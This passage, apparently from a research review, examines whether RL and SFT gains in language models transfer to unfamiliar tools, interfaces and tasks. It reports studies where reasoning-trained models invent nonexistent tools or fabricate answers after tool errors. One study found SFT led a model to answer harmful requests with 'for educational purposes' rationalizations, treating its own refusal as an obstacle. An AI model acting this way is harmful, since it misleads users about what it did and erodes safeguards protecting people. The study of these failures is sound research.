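The choice of model also limits how far the result generalizes. The researchers excluded Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct because it reached only 27.1% on the familiar tasks, and Qwen3-4B-Instruct because it reached 97.8% after just 20 updates. The collapse may be typical of a model near the limit of its ability. Longer outputs and extra answers did less damage with another family of many-to-one functions that was easier for Qwen2.5-7B.

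### Learning to combine functions

A closely related task gave a much more favourable result. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to apply string functions forwards. The model first memorized 25 functions with meaningless names such as `func_16`. It then trained with RL on problems that nest one function inside another, such as `func_16(func_15(x))`, without seeing the definitions again. The tests used the functions left out of these problems.

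After reinforcement learning on problems with two nested functions, accuracy rose from about 5% to 30% on problems with three nested functions and from 1% to 15% on problems with four. After reinforcement learning on single functions, accuracy on both was near zero. Training on correct solutions to the same two-function problems, which the model learned to imitate, gave at most 2.6% accuracy on three functions.

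The skill also helped in Countdown, the number-combining game that Park and colleagues studied. After RL on nested string functions, with no Countdown problems, accuracy with three numbers rose from about 17% to 35%. The model had earlier been trained in Countdown's basic skills, and a copy without that training failed completely. A general method thus carried over to a different kind of problem, but only where the model already had the knowledge to use it.

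Yuan and colleagues also examined the responses on three-function problems. Before RL on nested functions, more than half of the responses ignored the nesting altogether. Afterwards none did, so the model kept the strategy even when it got the answer wrong. Most of the remaining failures were mistakes in working out a single function.

The only sensible method for nested functions is to apply them in order, but an inversion task can also reward guessing. Pang and Wang chose inversion because they wanted several strategies to compete. A learned strategy may therefore be most at risk when training has also rewarded an easier one. The benefit of adding one-to-one functions fits this explanation, but a direct test would have to vary how often guessing succeeds while keeping the functions the same.

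Training on separate skills seems much less effective than training on combinations of them. *OMEGA* trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on pairs of mathematical skills without any problems that joined them. Accuracy on problems about rotated polygons rose from 13% to 69%, but problems that combined two skills typically improved by less than six points. Closely related pairs did better in further tests. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) also found that training on individual skills was not always enough for combined tasks, although training on combined tasks improved the individual skills too. If this holds for agents, practice with single function calls may not teach a model to use the result of one call to choose the next.

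### From symbolic logic to detective stories

Cao, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Reasoning Paradigms Induce Out-of-Domain Generalization in Language Models*, tested a larger change of subject. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B to imitate other models' solutions to three kinds of symbolic problem. In deduction, the model finds truth values that satisfy a logical formula; in induction, it predicts the next number in a sequence; and in abduction, it works backwards from a goal to the facts that could make it true. The models' scores rose by up to 14.6 points on tests written in ordinary language, which included detective puzzles, claims to verify and logic questions.

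A habit of reasoning from a question's premises as given could produce such gains. In one example, the premises include the false statement that Antarctica lies on the South Shetland Islands. The original Qwen3-8B corrects the geography and gets the logic question wrong. The version trained on deduction identifies the statement as odd but still reasons from the premises as given, and answers correctly.

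Other results make it doubtful that the models learned and applied three distinct strategies. Qwen3-8B's best score on detective puzzles was 44.5% after deduction training and 38.6% after abduction training, although abduction training should help most with these puzzles because they ask for the best explanation of the clues. Its best average over all the realistic tests was between 69.0% and 70.1% for each of the three kinds of training, so only small differences determine their ranking.

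The quality of the example solutions is a more serious difficulty. Both models got their best average scores on realistic tasks by imitating the deductions of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which solved only 33% of the deduction test. Cao and colleagues did not remove solutions with wrong answers. When Qwen3-8B imitated this teacher, its scores on the symbolic problems fell in 43 of 48 comparisons. Better symbolic reasoning therefore probably did not cause its gains on realistic tasks. The model may instead have learned something simpler from the examples, such as sticking to the stated premises or writing its answer in a clearer form.

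### New problems, longer problems and new methods

A longer problem may need the same strategy but more steps without a mistake. Park and colleagues warn that researchers often confuse combining skills in new ways with solving longer problems. In *Generalization in LLM Problem Solving*, Tong, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained small language models from scratch to find shortest paths on grid maps, which let them separate the effect of new surroundings from that of greater length.

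Pretraining used random walks on all the maps, including the test maps, so the models had already learned which points were connected. They then learned shortest paths on only one map. They found more than 90% of shortest paths on the other maps when the paths were no longer than those in training. On longer paths, success fell sharply, even on the map where they had learned shortest paths.

To find out why, Tong and colleagues split each long path into two parts short enough to be familiar and tested the model on each.

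| Share of test paths (%) | 21 to 30 steps | 31 to 40 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Model finds the whole path | 77.4 | 53.0 |
| Model finds both parts separately | 84.6 | 79.6 |
| Model finds the whole path, among those where it finds both parts | 81.1 | 58.9 |

The model usually still found both parts but became much worse at producing the whole path. This decline accounts for about 0.796 × (81.1 − 58.9) = 17.7 points of the 24.4-point fall in success. However, these models wrote the path without writing any reasoning first. A model that can write "first go to this junction" might join the parts more reliably.

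Yuan and colleagues' results show a similar shortfall. Their model solved 64% of two-function problems, which would correspond to 80% accuracy per function if errors were independent. At that rate it should have solved 51% of three-function problems, but it solved 27%. Some functions lengthen the string, which may have made the later steps harder.

*OMEGA* distinguishes three kinds of novelty in mathematics: harder problems of a familiar type, problems that combine familiar skills, and problems that need a different method. RL on the two easiest difficulty levels transferred well to harder problems in some subjects. On one type of logic puzzle, accuracy rose from 30% to 91% at the trained levels and reached 83% at harder levels. But accuracy on the hardest greatest common divisor problems stayed at 3%, even when training included all the easier levels.

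Keeping a learned strategy can also be a mistake when a new problem needs a different method. A training problem asks how many five-letter words one can form from three c's, two a's and two t's, which the model can solve by listing cases. A test problem asks how many words of length n one can form from n − 1 copies each of a, b and c. Listing cases becomes unmanageable as n grows, but the model can count the 3ⁿ words possible without the limit on copies and subtract the three that use one letter n times, which gives 3ⁿ − 3.

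RL rarely helped with problems of this kind. On the set about matrix rank, it lowered the base model's accuracy from 70% to 40%, while raising accuracy on familiar rank problems by 56 points. On another set, accuracy rose by ten points, but when the researchers read the responses, they found that the model was still using the familiar method, which happened to work on the simpler problems.

### How to test this with tools

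None of these experiments tested tool use. The closest was a small trial in which Pang and Wang trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. With ordinary training, the model's success rate reached 24% and then dropped below 10%. When they mixed in puzzles that the model had to solve within two moves of the shortest solution, the rate rose to about 30%. Pang and Wang measured progress only on Sokoban and did not label the model's strategies.

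The evidence from agents is also indirect. Xi and colleagues describe an agent that was trained on household chores and failed to refine its search queries, and Liu and colleagues found that held-out scores usually fell when agents acted without written reasoning. Neither team counted how often an agent used a particular strategy before and after its tools changed.

Such a count might be easier with tools than with text alone, because the tool calls show much of the strategy. Suppose a customer of a simulated airline has twenty bookings and wants to change the one to Denver, but doesn't know its number. An agent can filter the bookings by destination or open them one at a time. A program could identify which strategy the agent used by checking its calls, without a language model as judge.

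1. Train one copy of a model with enough calls for either strategy to succeed. Train another with a limit that makes opening every booking fail, as a counterpart to the one-to-one functions.
2. Measure how often the base model and both copies use each strategy with the training tools.
3. Rename the functions and change their arguments. In a separate test, replace the airline with a hospital whose appointment system allows the same two strategies. Keep the number of records and the necessary steps the same, so that the test doesn't also become longer.
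4. Label every trajectory without considering whether it succeeded, and count runs that get stuck separately.
5. Repeat the training several times to see how much the results vary by chance.

If a trained copy filters more often than the base model with the old tools but no more often with the new ones, its strategy was tied to the old tools. If it still filters with the new tools but succeeds less often, the strategy has survived, and researchers should check whether the drop comes from how the copy carries out the strategy or from the new interface.

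## Whether the failure lies in the reasoning or in the interface

An agent that learned to filter airline bookings may fail at hospital tasks because it no longer thinks of filtering, or because it filters correctly but calls a function that doesn't exist there. Both attempts score zero. The second failure comes from the interface, which includes tool names, argument formats, the available tools and the harness. If such failures are common, low held-out scores understate how much reasoning carries over.

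### Changing one thing at a time

Suppose a customer wants to fly from Denver to Boston on 21 May, and the agent's training included an invented function, `find_flights(origin, destination, date)`. For the test, researchers rename the function and swap its first two arguments, giving `lookup_routes(destination, origin, date)`. The function still does the same job, and the prompt contains the new schema.

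| The agent's call | Result | Source of the failure |
|---|---|---|
| `find_flights("DEN", "BOS", "2026-05-21")` | Error: unknown function | Interface |
| `lookup_routes("DEN", "BOS", "2026-05-21")` | Flights from Boston to Denver | Interface |
| `lookup_routes(origin="DEN", destination="BOS", date="2026-05-21")` | The right flights | – |
| `lookup_routes(origin="DEN", destination="BOS", date="2026-05-12")` | Flights on the wrong day | Reasoning |

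In the second call, the agent uses the new name but keeps the old argument order, and it gets no error message. Many harnesses require the agent to name each argument, so their order doesn't matter.

Researchers can separate the two kinds of failure by running the same task with both schemas. The first two calls would have worked with the old schema and name, but the wrong date fails under either schema. Researchers can also keep the schema and change only the task. For example, an agent trained to change bookings could use the same functions to work out compensation for a delay. If it does badly, unfamiliar names and formats cannot be the reason.

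### Rephrased requests and similar tools

Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor (2025), in *On the Robustness of Agentic Function Calling*, made two separate changes to 200 single-turn tasks from BFCL. In one test, a language model rephrased the request without changing its meaning. In the other, they kept the request the same but added about three related functions, which raised the average number available from 2.7 to 5.6. The models date from 2024, and none received further training. The table gives some of the scores in percent.

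| Model | Original | Rephrased request | Similar tools added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 97.5 | 85.0 | 96.5 |
| Llama3.1-70B | 96.5 | 82.5 | 92.5 |
| Granite3.1-8B | 94.5 | 77.0 | 87.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 91.5 | 84.5 | 89.0 |
| o1-mini | 90.5 | 77.0 | 88.5 |

Rephrasing the requests lowers scores much more, mostly because of the grader. For one request about the humidity in "Miami,Florida", the grader accepts "Miami", "Miami, Florida" or "FL" as the location. When the rephrased request says "Miami,FL", the models give "Miami, FL", which the grader marks wrong because it isn't on the list. Mismatched argument values like this account for 70% to 90% of the errors on rephrased requests. Qwen2.5-72B failed 30 of the 200 rephrased requests. If 70% to 90% of those failures were harmless mismatches, only three to nine real errors remain, compared with five errors of any kind on the original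 requests.

Similar tools cause smaller losses, but those losses are more often real. One agent, when asked for Manchester United's position in the Premier League, called a new function that returns the whole league table instead of the function that looks up a single team. Even this mistake might not matter in a longer task, because the agent could read the position from the table.

### Renamed tools after training

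Those experiments test how robust a finished model is, but they don't test whether training makes it depend on particular tools. Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing this in *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 6,050 questions about places in Beijing, using 12 tools. To find a location from a phone number, for example, the agent calls `caller_id_lookup` for the place's name and then `search_map_coordinates` for its position. They trained one copy with SFT and another with RL, then changed one part of the environment at a time.

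Both copies handled simple format changes, such as renaming the field `arguments` to `args` or returning results as a table instead of structured data. Replacing tool names with random labels such as `Tool_2A3D` hurt performance more, especially for the SFT copy, and the harm grew as training continued. The tasks and functions stayed the same, so this loss comes from the interface.

Both copies also did badly when the researchers reversed the dependency between two tools. The new documentation stated the reversed order, but the agents often followed the one from training. This is closer to a failure of reasoning, because the agents can read the names and write valid calls but don't revise their plans.

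For the hardest test of each type, Lv and colleagues also give scores for the original model and for a version that learned from altered examples. The first three rows show the change in accuracy from the unaltered environment, in percentage points.

| Test | Original model | After SFT | After SFT with altered examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tool name, but the description now forbids its use | −29.8 | −50.4 | −4.1 |
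| Tool replies that the agent must use another tool | −8.5 | −45.3 | −5.3 |
| Order of dependence reversed | −8.5 | −28.0 | −9.8 |
| Correct refusals after a fatal tool error (%) | 12.2 | 0.2 | 99.6 |

Ordinary SFT made the model lose more in every row, although part of this may reflect that a trained model has more accuracy to lose. The altered examples removed most of the damage. Their generator had no information about the test variations, but it produced redirected tools and fatal errors, which are the changes in two of the four tests. The last column therefore shows that a model can learn to handle such changes, but it is weaker evidence that the model would handle a new kind of change.

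In *ToolRobustBench*, Zheng, Wu and Chang (2026) tried to find the step at which a tool call first goes wrong. They altered the tool descriptions, the request, the tool's output or the conditions under which the tool runs, and tested seven models on 15,456 altered and unaltered tasks. A program checks whether the agent made a call, chose the right tool, filled in the arguments and interpreted the result. If a wrong argument follows from choosing the wrong tool, the program records the tool choice as the source of the error.

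Altered outputs lowered performance more than altered names and descriptions did. Some of these outputs lacked evidence or contained misleading candidates, so handling them takes judgement as well as familiarity with a format. Each task has only one tool call, so the results don't cover errors that build up over a long run.

### When the set of tools grows

A company that adds functions to its agent also changes the interface for old tasks. *EvoHarnessBench* (Ke, Patil and colleagues, 2026) measures how such growth affects a model whose parameters stay the same. The benchmark arranges 802 existing tasks into 17 streams of three to six stages. At each stage, the harness gains tools, written procedures called skills, or helper agents that each control some of the tools. Nothing is removed, so every task remains solvable with the functions it had when it first appeared.

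The benchmark's measure of forgetting is backward transfer. If n_i is the number of test tasks introduced at stage i, P_{i,i} the pass rate on them at that stage and P_{T,i} the pass rate on the same tasks at the final stage T, then

BWT = Σ n_i (P_{T,i} − P_{i,i}) / Σ n_i

where both sums run over all stages before the last. A negative value means that the agent got worse at old tasks as its harness grew. Suppose the pass rate on the old tasks falls from 50% to 40%. The formula gives −10 points, while the relative change is −20%. Ke and colleagues call their measure relative in the main text, but the formula in their appendix is the plain difference.

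The largest loss in their summary is 34.7%, for GPT-5 running in the Codex harness as the number of helper agents grew. The tasks came from Agents' Last Exam, a set of difficult computer tasks. The figure must be relative, because GPT-5 passed only 5.3% of these tasks even with just the helpers each one needed. With all the helpers available, it passed 4.2%, or on average fewer than three of the 63 tasks, so a loss of a third is only one or two tasks.

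The largest losses were 5.3% from adding tools and 4.0% from adding skills, although an overview at the start of the paper gives bigger drops of 12.1% for tools, 13.8% for skills and 46.4% for helpers. On office tasks from EnterpriseOps-Gym, however, GPT-5 passed 30.2% with the whole catalogue and 26.0% with only the tools each task required, though it used almost three times as many tokens with the whole catalogue. Extra functions may have helped because these tasks take many steps and the grader checks the outcome, so an agent can use an additional function to look something up. In the single-call tests of Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor, an extra function could only be a wrong choice.

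Ke and colleagues also examined office tasks that the agent had solved with few helpers but failed with more. The new helpers seldom distracted it. More often, it stopped calling a helper it had used successfully before. Some of these failures may be ordinary variation between runs, and repeating the tasks with the original helpers would show whether they are.

In the same setting, a method that rewrites the harness's code after practice tasks raised GPT-5's pass rate from 8.8% to 18.5% without changing the model. Much of GPT-5's apparent weakness at coordinating helpers could therefore be fixed by changing the harness.

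### Which tools the agent sees

Large tool libraries don't fit in a prompt, so a separate program often selects a short menu of tools before the agent starts. *The Menu Is an Execution Prior* (Yan, Lin and Wang, 2026) varied only this menu. The experiment used 304 tasks from ToolBench, a benchmark with more than 16,000 functions. The agent was always Qwen2.5-72B, with 32 tools on its menu and at most eight calls.

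Most menu programs look for tools whose descriptions resemble the request. If a customer wants a receipt by email, such a program finds `SendEmailReceipt` but may omit `GetCustomerEmail`, which supplies the address. Yan and colleagues' program learns from successful runs which tools supply the inputs for others. It tries to include the whole chain and lists the tools in an order the agent can follow.

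| Menu | Tasks solved (%) |
|---|---|
| Official menu | 73.7 |
| Same tools in the learned order | 77.3 |
| Learned selection and order | 89.8 |

With the new tool menu, the model solved 50 of the 80 tasks it had failed with the official one, or more than 60%, and failed one that it had previously solved. In 27 of those 50 tasks, the official menu had lacked at least one tool from the reference solution, and in another 11 the first necessary tool was missing or too far down the list. It would have been hard to make up for a missing tool with better reasoning. The new menu also improved the results of three different models, by 16.1, 12.8 and 6.9 points.

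These gains come only partly from the interface, because a menu that lists tools in the order they are used also gives the agent part of the plan. The grading also looks lenient. The official menu contained the complete reference chain in 51.0% of tasks, yet the agent got credit for 73.7%. Some of these successes may have used other valid tools, but the new menu's advantage shrank under a stricter judge. On 50 hard tasks, it beat its best rival by 70% to 54% when GPT-3.5 graded the answers, but by only 34% to 30%, or two tasks, when GPT-5.5 did.

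Training the menu program on one library helped little with another. Yan and colleagues fixed its weights on ToolBench and applied them to 2,000 tasks from a different benchmark. There, 25.4% of its menus contained a complete chain, compared with 24.7% for ordinary text search.

### Invented tools after reasoning training

Training a model to reason may also introduce a new failure. *The Reasoning Trap* (Yin, Sha and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model reports that it lacks the tool it needs. Its requests, such as a question about the current time in a particular town, are written around 296 tools, and a model cannot answer them from memory. The model has either no tools (the no-tool test) or one irrelevant tool, such as a calculator for a question about the weather (the distractor test). A language model judges whether the response invents a tool or misuses the irrelevant one.

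Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did one or the other in 34.8% of the no-tool tests and 54.7% of the distractor tests. After RL on tool tasks that required it to reason before acting, the rates rose to 90.2% and 100%. Yet its score on BFCL's multi-turn tasks rose from 13.6% to 23.5%, and its ability to follow instructions hardly changed. An ordinary benchmark that always supplies the right tool would have shown only the improvement.

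Yin and colleagues then trained the original model by RL without tools on GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems. Both rates of invented or misused tools rose again as the model got better at mathematics, so the problem isn't limited to training with tools.

To find out whether reasoning or RL was responsible, they repeated the tool training without the written reasoning. The rates rose only to 41.4% and 63.6%. However, this version also learned much less. Its average reward on the training tasks rose from 0.22 to 0.28, compared with 0.45 for the version that reasoned first. Part of the difference could therefore come from how much training changed each model. Comparing the two versions at the same reward would be fairer.

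Qwen3 models avoid that difficulty because users can turn their written reasoning on and off without training. For the 8B model, turning it on raised the rate in the distractor test from 36.2% to 56.8%, but in the no-tool test only from 4.1% to 5.4%. For the 32B model, the distractor rate rose less, from 46.6% to 50.7%, and the no-tool rate rose more, from 5.1% to 8.8%. The prompt may contribute to the distractor results, since reasoning models are given a prompt that tells them to think and then call functions.

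The failure may also come from the rewards used in training. Every GSM8K problem has an answer, so a model is never rewarded for saying that it can't solve one. Lv and colleagues saw similar behaviour in their RL-trained agent. After a fatal error, it often remarked that the tool was unavailable but then made up an answer. They suggest that rewarding the final result trains a model to finish no matter what.

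Telling the model not to use tools it didn't have lowered the no-tool rate only from 90.2% to 87.5%. Further training on pairs of good and bad responses lowered it to 55.8%, but the reward on tool tasks fell from 0.45 to 0.34.

### How much of the gap each explanation could cover

None of these studies measures how much of the gap between held-in and held-out gains comes from the interface, but a rough calculation can set limits. If an obstacle in the new interface blocks a share q of the tasks for the base model and the trained model alike, both scores shrink by the same factor, and so does the gain:

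measured gain = (1 − q) × gain without the obstacle

In the menu study, success rose from 73.7% to 89.8%, which suggests that the official menu blocked about 18% of the tasks that the agent could otherwise solve (1 − 73.7/89.8). Xi and colleagues found a held-in gain of 41.5 points and a held-out gain of 3.4 points for their 7B model. Blocking 18% of tasks would reduce a 41.5-point gain to 34 points, which accounts for about a fifth of the 38-point gap between the held-in and held-out gains.

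Other obstacles could be larger. The MAVEN scaffold doubled GPT-5's accuracy without training, though it also checks results and breaks up the work. But the base model in the grid already averaged 37% across the five environments, so a shared obstacle could block at most 63% of their tasks. That would explain 26 points, or about two thirds of the gap, so at least a third must have another cause.

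One possible explanation is that training made the model dependent on the old interface, creating an obstacle that affects only the trained model. Lv and colleagues showed that this can happen, and dependence on listed actions may have caused the same problem for the agent trained in BabyAI. It isn't inevitable, since the coding-trained Kimi K2.7 probably kept its gains under harnesses that were new to it. Invented tools probably explain little of the measured gap, because most benchmarks supply every tool the agent needs, but they could matter much more in real use.

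The rest of the gap would come from reasoning that doesn't carry over, or from knowledge of the training environment that is useless elsewhere. To measure each share, researchers could test the base and trained models on old and new tasks, using both the old and new schemas for each task. A translating server like the one in *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents* would keep the underlying functions the same. Suppose the trained model's gains over the base model, in points, are as follows.

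| | Old schemas | New schemas |
|---|---|---|
| Old tasks | +40 | +28 |
| New tasks | +12 | +6 |

The total gap in this invented example is 34 points. Changing the schemas removes 12 points on the old tasks but only 6 on the new ones, where the gain is smaller to begin with. The interface accounts for between 18% and 35% of the gap, depending on whether the tasks or the schemas are changed first.

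The experiment should also include tasks that lack a necessary function, with invented calls and correct refusals counted separately. A second model could be trained on the same tasks with function names and argument orders that change at random. If its gains carry over to the new schemas much better than the first model's, the first model had come to depend on its old interface. If both models still improve little on new tasks with the old schemas, the main limit is what they learned about solving the tasks.

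## Whether imitation or reinforcement learning transfers better

Renaming the tools hurt Lv and colleagues' SFT-trained agent more than their RL-trained one, which fits the popular slogan "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes". RL alone doesn't guarantee transfer, since Xi and colleagues used it throughout and still found small held-out gains. But it might transfer better than imitation when both methods use the same training tasks.

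### New rules for a card game

In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B on two tasks. In the first, the model gets four playing cards and must combine their values into an expression that equals 24. Jacks, queens and kings all count as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In the second, the model follows a route through city streets. It chooses compass directions such as "northeast" in training and relative ones such as "slightly left" in the test. The prompt states the rule in both training and the test.

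Both tasks have a text version and an image version. For the image versions, another test keeps the rules but changes the images, using red suits instead of black or other cities instead of New York. In each comparison, a model that has already had some SFT receives either more SFT or RL, with equal computation. Scores are percentages, and those in the first two navigation rows are for single steps.

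| What is new in the test | Starting model | More SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card values, text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Card values, images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Words for directions, text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Words for directions, images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |
| Colour of the cards | 23.6 | 13.7 | 41.2 |
| Cities | 16.7 | 11.1 | 77.8 |

RL improved every score, while SFT lowered them all. The largest drop, from 80.8% to 1.3%, is probably weak evidence about navigation ability. Picking directions at random should score higher than 1.3%, so the SFT model was probably still answering with compass directions. That would be an interface error, like calling a function by its old name.

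The RL gains also depended on feedback from an automatic checker, which the model could use to revise its answers during training. Chu and colleagues varied the number of checking rounds in the text card game while keeping the total computation the same. The score under the new card values rose by 0.48 points with one round, 2.15 with three, 2.99 with five and 5.99 with ten. Much of the benefit may therefore come from practice at correcting mistakes.

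### Training on mathematics, testing on other subjects

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li et al., 2025) tested more than 20 open-weight reasoning models and found that most of those that did well in mathematics failed to carry their gains to other domains. Models trained with reinforcement learning transferred better than those trained with supervised fine-tuning, but the models also differed in size, training data and base model.

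For a controlled comparison, the researchers trained three copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same 47,000 or so mathematics problems. They trained two to imitate correct solutions from the larger Qwen3-32B, one with that model's long reasoning included and one without it. They trained the third with reinforcement learning (GRPO).

They measure transfer with a Transferability Index. For a group g of benchmarks, they first average the relative gains over the base model:

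ΔR_g = mean of (R_model − R_base) / R_base

Then they divide by the same average for mathematics:

TI_g = 100 × ΔR_g / ΔR_math

The RL model's scores on the four mathematics benchmarks rose from 13.0% to 55.7%, 9.3% to 38.0%, 60.4% to 87.8% and 27.9% to 33.8%. These are relative gains of 3.285, 3.086, 0.454 and 0.211, with a mean of 1.759. On four tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions, the relative gains are 1.820, 0.093, 0.012 and 0.140, with a mean of 0.516. The index is 100 × 0.516 / 1.759 = 29.3. For the SFT model with long reasoning, the index is −41.2 because its scores on all four of these tasks fell, including a drop from 69.2% to 42.3% on instruction following.

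Relative gains give great weight to benchmarks on which the base model did badly. The relative gain of 1.820 comes from CoQA (questions about a passage), where the RL model rose from 10.0% to 28.2%. Without CoQA, the RL model's index would be only 4.6. A small gain in mathematics also inflates the index. The SFT model without long reasoning gets +741.5 for other kinds of reasoning, largely because it hardly improved at mathematics.

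The scores themselves are easier to interpret. These are the results for other kinds of reasoning, in percent.

| Benchmark | Base model | SFT, long reasoning | SFT, no long reasoning | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 48.7 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 23.5 | 40.6 |
| HeadQA (medicine) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 35.0 | 40.2 |
| ACPBench (agent planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 69.3 | 65.4 |

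Agent planning is the closest of these subjects to tool use because its questions are about actions and their effects, although the model has no tools. Both SFT models beat the RL model on this subject by three or four points. Most of the improvement over the base model may come from learning to answer in a usable form, since Cheng and colleagues measured 54.3% on ACPBench for the same base model.

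ACPBench also has the most influence on the index for this group. Huan and colleagues give 79.6 for RL and 68.6 for SFT with long reasoning, but recalculating the index from their scores gives 83.9 and 85.7. The published 68.6 is also the SFT model's ACPBench score, so someone may have copied the wrong number. RL's advantage in this experiment is therefore clear in programming and in tasks that need little reasoning, but not in planning.

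### Why RL might do less damage

Training is on-policy when the model learns from answers it has just produced, as in ordinary RL but not usually in SFT. The later version of *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, names on-policy training as the main cause of transfer, whether the learning signal comes from rewards or supervision.

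Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, explain why on-policy training might preserve old abilities. They measure how far training moves a model with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) ln(P(y) / Q(y))

One experiment uses a small network that receives an image of a handwritten digit and must output any digit of the same parity, so any even digit is correct for a 4. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the network initially outputs "4" with probability 0.4, "8" with probability 0.1, and an odd digit the rest of the time.

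1. RL samples answers from the network, so "4" comes up four times as often as "8".
2. Both answers earn the same reward, and odd digits earn nothing.
3. In the idealized case, training removes the odd digits and keeps the ratio between the correct answers, giving "4" a probability of 0.8 and "8" a probability of 0.2. The divergence of the new distribution from the old one is 0.8 ln 2 + 0.2 ln 2 = 0.69.
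4. SFT on examples that all say "8" also reaches a perfect score, but its divergence is ln(1/0.1) = 2.30.

Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, RL finds the perfect solution closest to the starting model, even without a penalty for moving away from it. In the model of Cheng and colleagues, RL without such a penalty instead converges to whichever valid strategies were most probable at the start. Here, it would always answer "4". The divergence would be 0.92, still much lower than that of the SFT solution.

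To measure forgetting, the researchers had first trained the network to recognize clothing too. After training it on digits, they plotted its loss of skill with clothing against KL divergence, and the results for SFT and RL followed the same curve (R² = 0.96). A network trained by SFT on the correct answers closest to its original ones forgot even less than the RL network. This is good evidence that forgetting depends more on KL divergence than on the training method.

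In the language-model experiments, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct was trained separately on mathematics, science questions and tool use, with dozens of settings for each method. At similar scores on the new task, RL preserved more of the model's earlier abilities than imitation did. Forgetting was less closely related to KL divergence (R² = 0.71) than in the digit experiments.

Unlike SFT, RL also learns from wrong answers. On the science questions, RL that used only correct attempts preserved old abilities about as well as GRPO. A method that learned from other models' right and wrong answers behaved like SFT. Training on the model's own attempts therefore seems to matter more than training on wrong answers.

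Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion with other tasks in *Retaining by Doing*. They trained the SFT models to imitate correct answers from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and trained the RL models with GRPO. A negative loss means the average score rose on tasks other than the one trained on. All figures are in percentage points.

| Model and training task | SFT gain | SFT loss elsewhere | RL gain | RL loss elsewhere |
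|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, general knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, following instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, general knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |

Removing RL's penalty for moving away from the base model usually made little difference to forgetting. SFT caused much less forgetting when the model imitated its own correct answers and produced a fresh set before each pass through the data, but it still caused severe forgetting when all the answers came from the original model. So a developer can get much of the protection against forgetting without RL, provided the model regenerates the examples as it trains.

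KL divergence predicted forgetting less well in these experiments, with a correlation of 0.52. When Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct learned general knowledge from its own original answers, the divergence was 3.0 and it lost 14.0 points elsewhere. When it imitated the larger Llama model, the divergence was 9.2 but it lost only 11.9 points.

More fundamentally, both teams measured forgetting rather than transfer. In the table, RL's largest gain outside the training task is half a point. RL avoids losses on other tasks by staying close to the base model, but a model that barely changes on those tasks has little chance to improve on them.

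### When SFT transfers and RL forgets

Short training may explain some of SFT's poor results. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 20,480 mathematics problems with long, correct solutions by Qwen3-32B. After one pass through the data, the model had improved a lot in mathematics and a little in science and programming, but had become worse at following instructions, the same pattern Huan and colleagues found. After eight passes, its score had risen from 37.5% to 55.1% on LiveCodeBench, from 44.1% to 63.3% on GPQA-Diamond and from 64.2% to 68.9% on instruction following. Several scores fell below the base model's before recovering, so a researcher who stopped early would have seen only a loss on those tests.

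Learning the answer format cannot explain most of these gains. Another copy of the model, trained on the same problems and final solutions but without the exploratory reasoning that led to them, reached only 40.3% on LiveCodeBench and 48.3% on GPQA-Diamond. The quality of the solutions also mattered, since the LiveCodeBench score fell to 20.4% with human-written solutions of mixed quality. The smallest model in the study, with 1.7 billion parameters, gained little or got worse even with the good solutions.

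Ren and colleagues also trained the 14B model with GRPO on the same problems for the same number of updates. SFT did better on all five reasoning benchmarks, three of them outside mathematics. Ren and colleagues don't conclude that SFT is generally better, because the two methods used different amounts of computation and GRPO is sensitive to the choice of reward.

The SFT that produced these gains also made the model more likely to answer harmful requests, often after justifying the answer with phrases such as "for educational purposes". Such rationalizations appeared in 67.3% of its responses to these requests, compared with 6.3% for the base model. Ren and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to keep looking for ways around obstacles and treated its own refusal as another obstacle.

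RL can also cause forgetting, as Xi and colleagues found after training a model in BabyAI. In a mathematical simulation by Chen and colleagues, RL began to cause forgetting when the new task was very far from what the model already did, which might also happen with radically unfamiliar tools. Cheng and colleagues' theory predicts that SFT causes more forgetting than RL, but in their comparison of Qwen and Gemma, the SFT version of Qwen beat the RL versions on GPQA-Diamond.

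### The evidence from tools

Most of this evidence comes from models without tools. Chu et al., Huan et al., Chen et al., Ren et al. and Cheng et al. compared SFT and RL in models that had no tools, although Chu et al.'s navigation task involves a series of actions. Shenfeld et al. trained one model on tool use but measured forgetting on general benchmarks that require no tools.

Lv and colleagues compared the two methods on tools with misleading names. The SFT agent often called the wrong tool, while the RL agent made fewer such errors. They suggest that penalties for wrong calls force an RL agent to read the tool descriptions, whereas an SFT agent can learn to associate a name with a situation. However, the tools still did the same jobs as in training.

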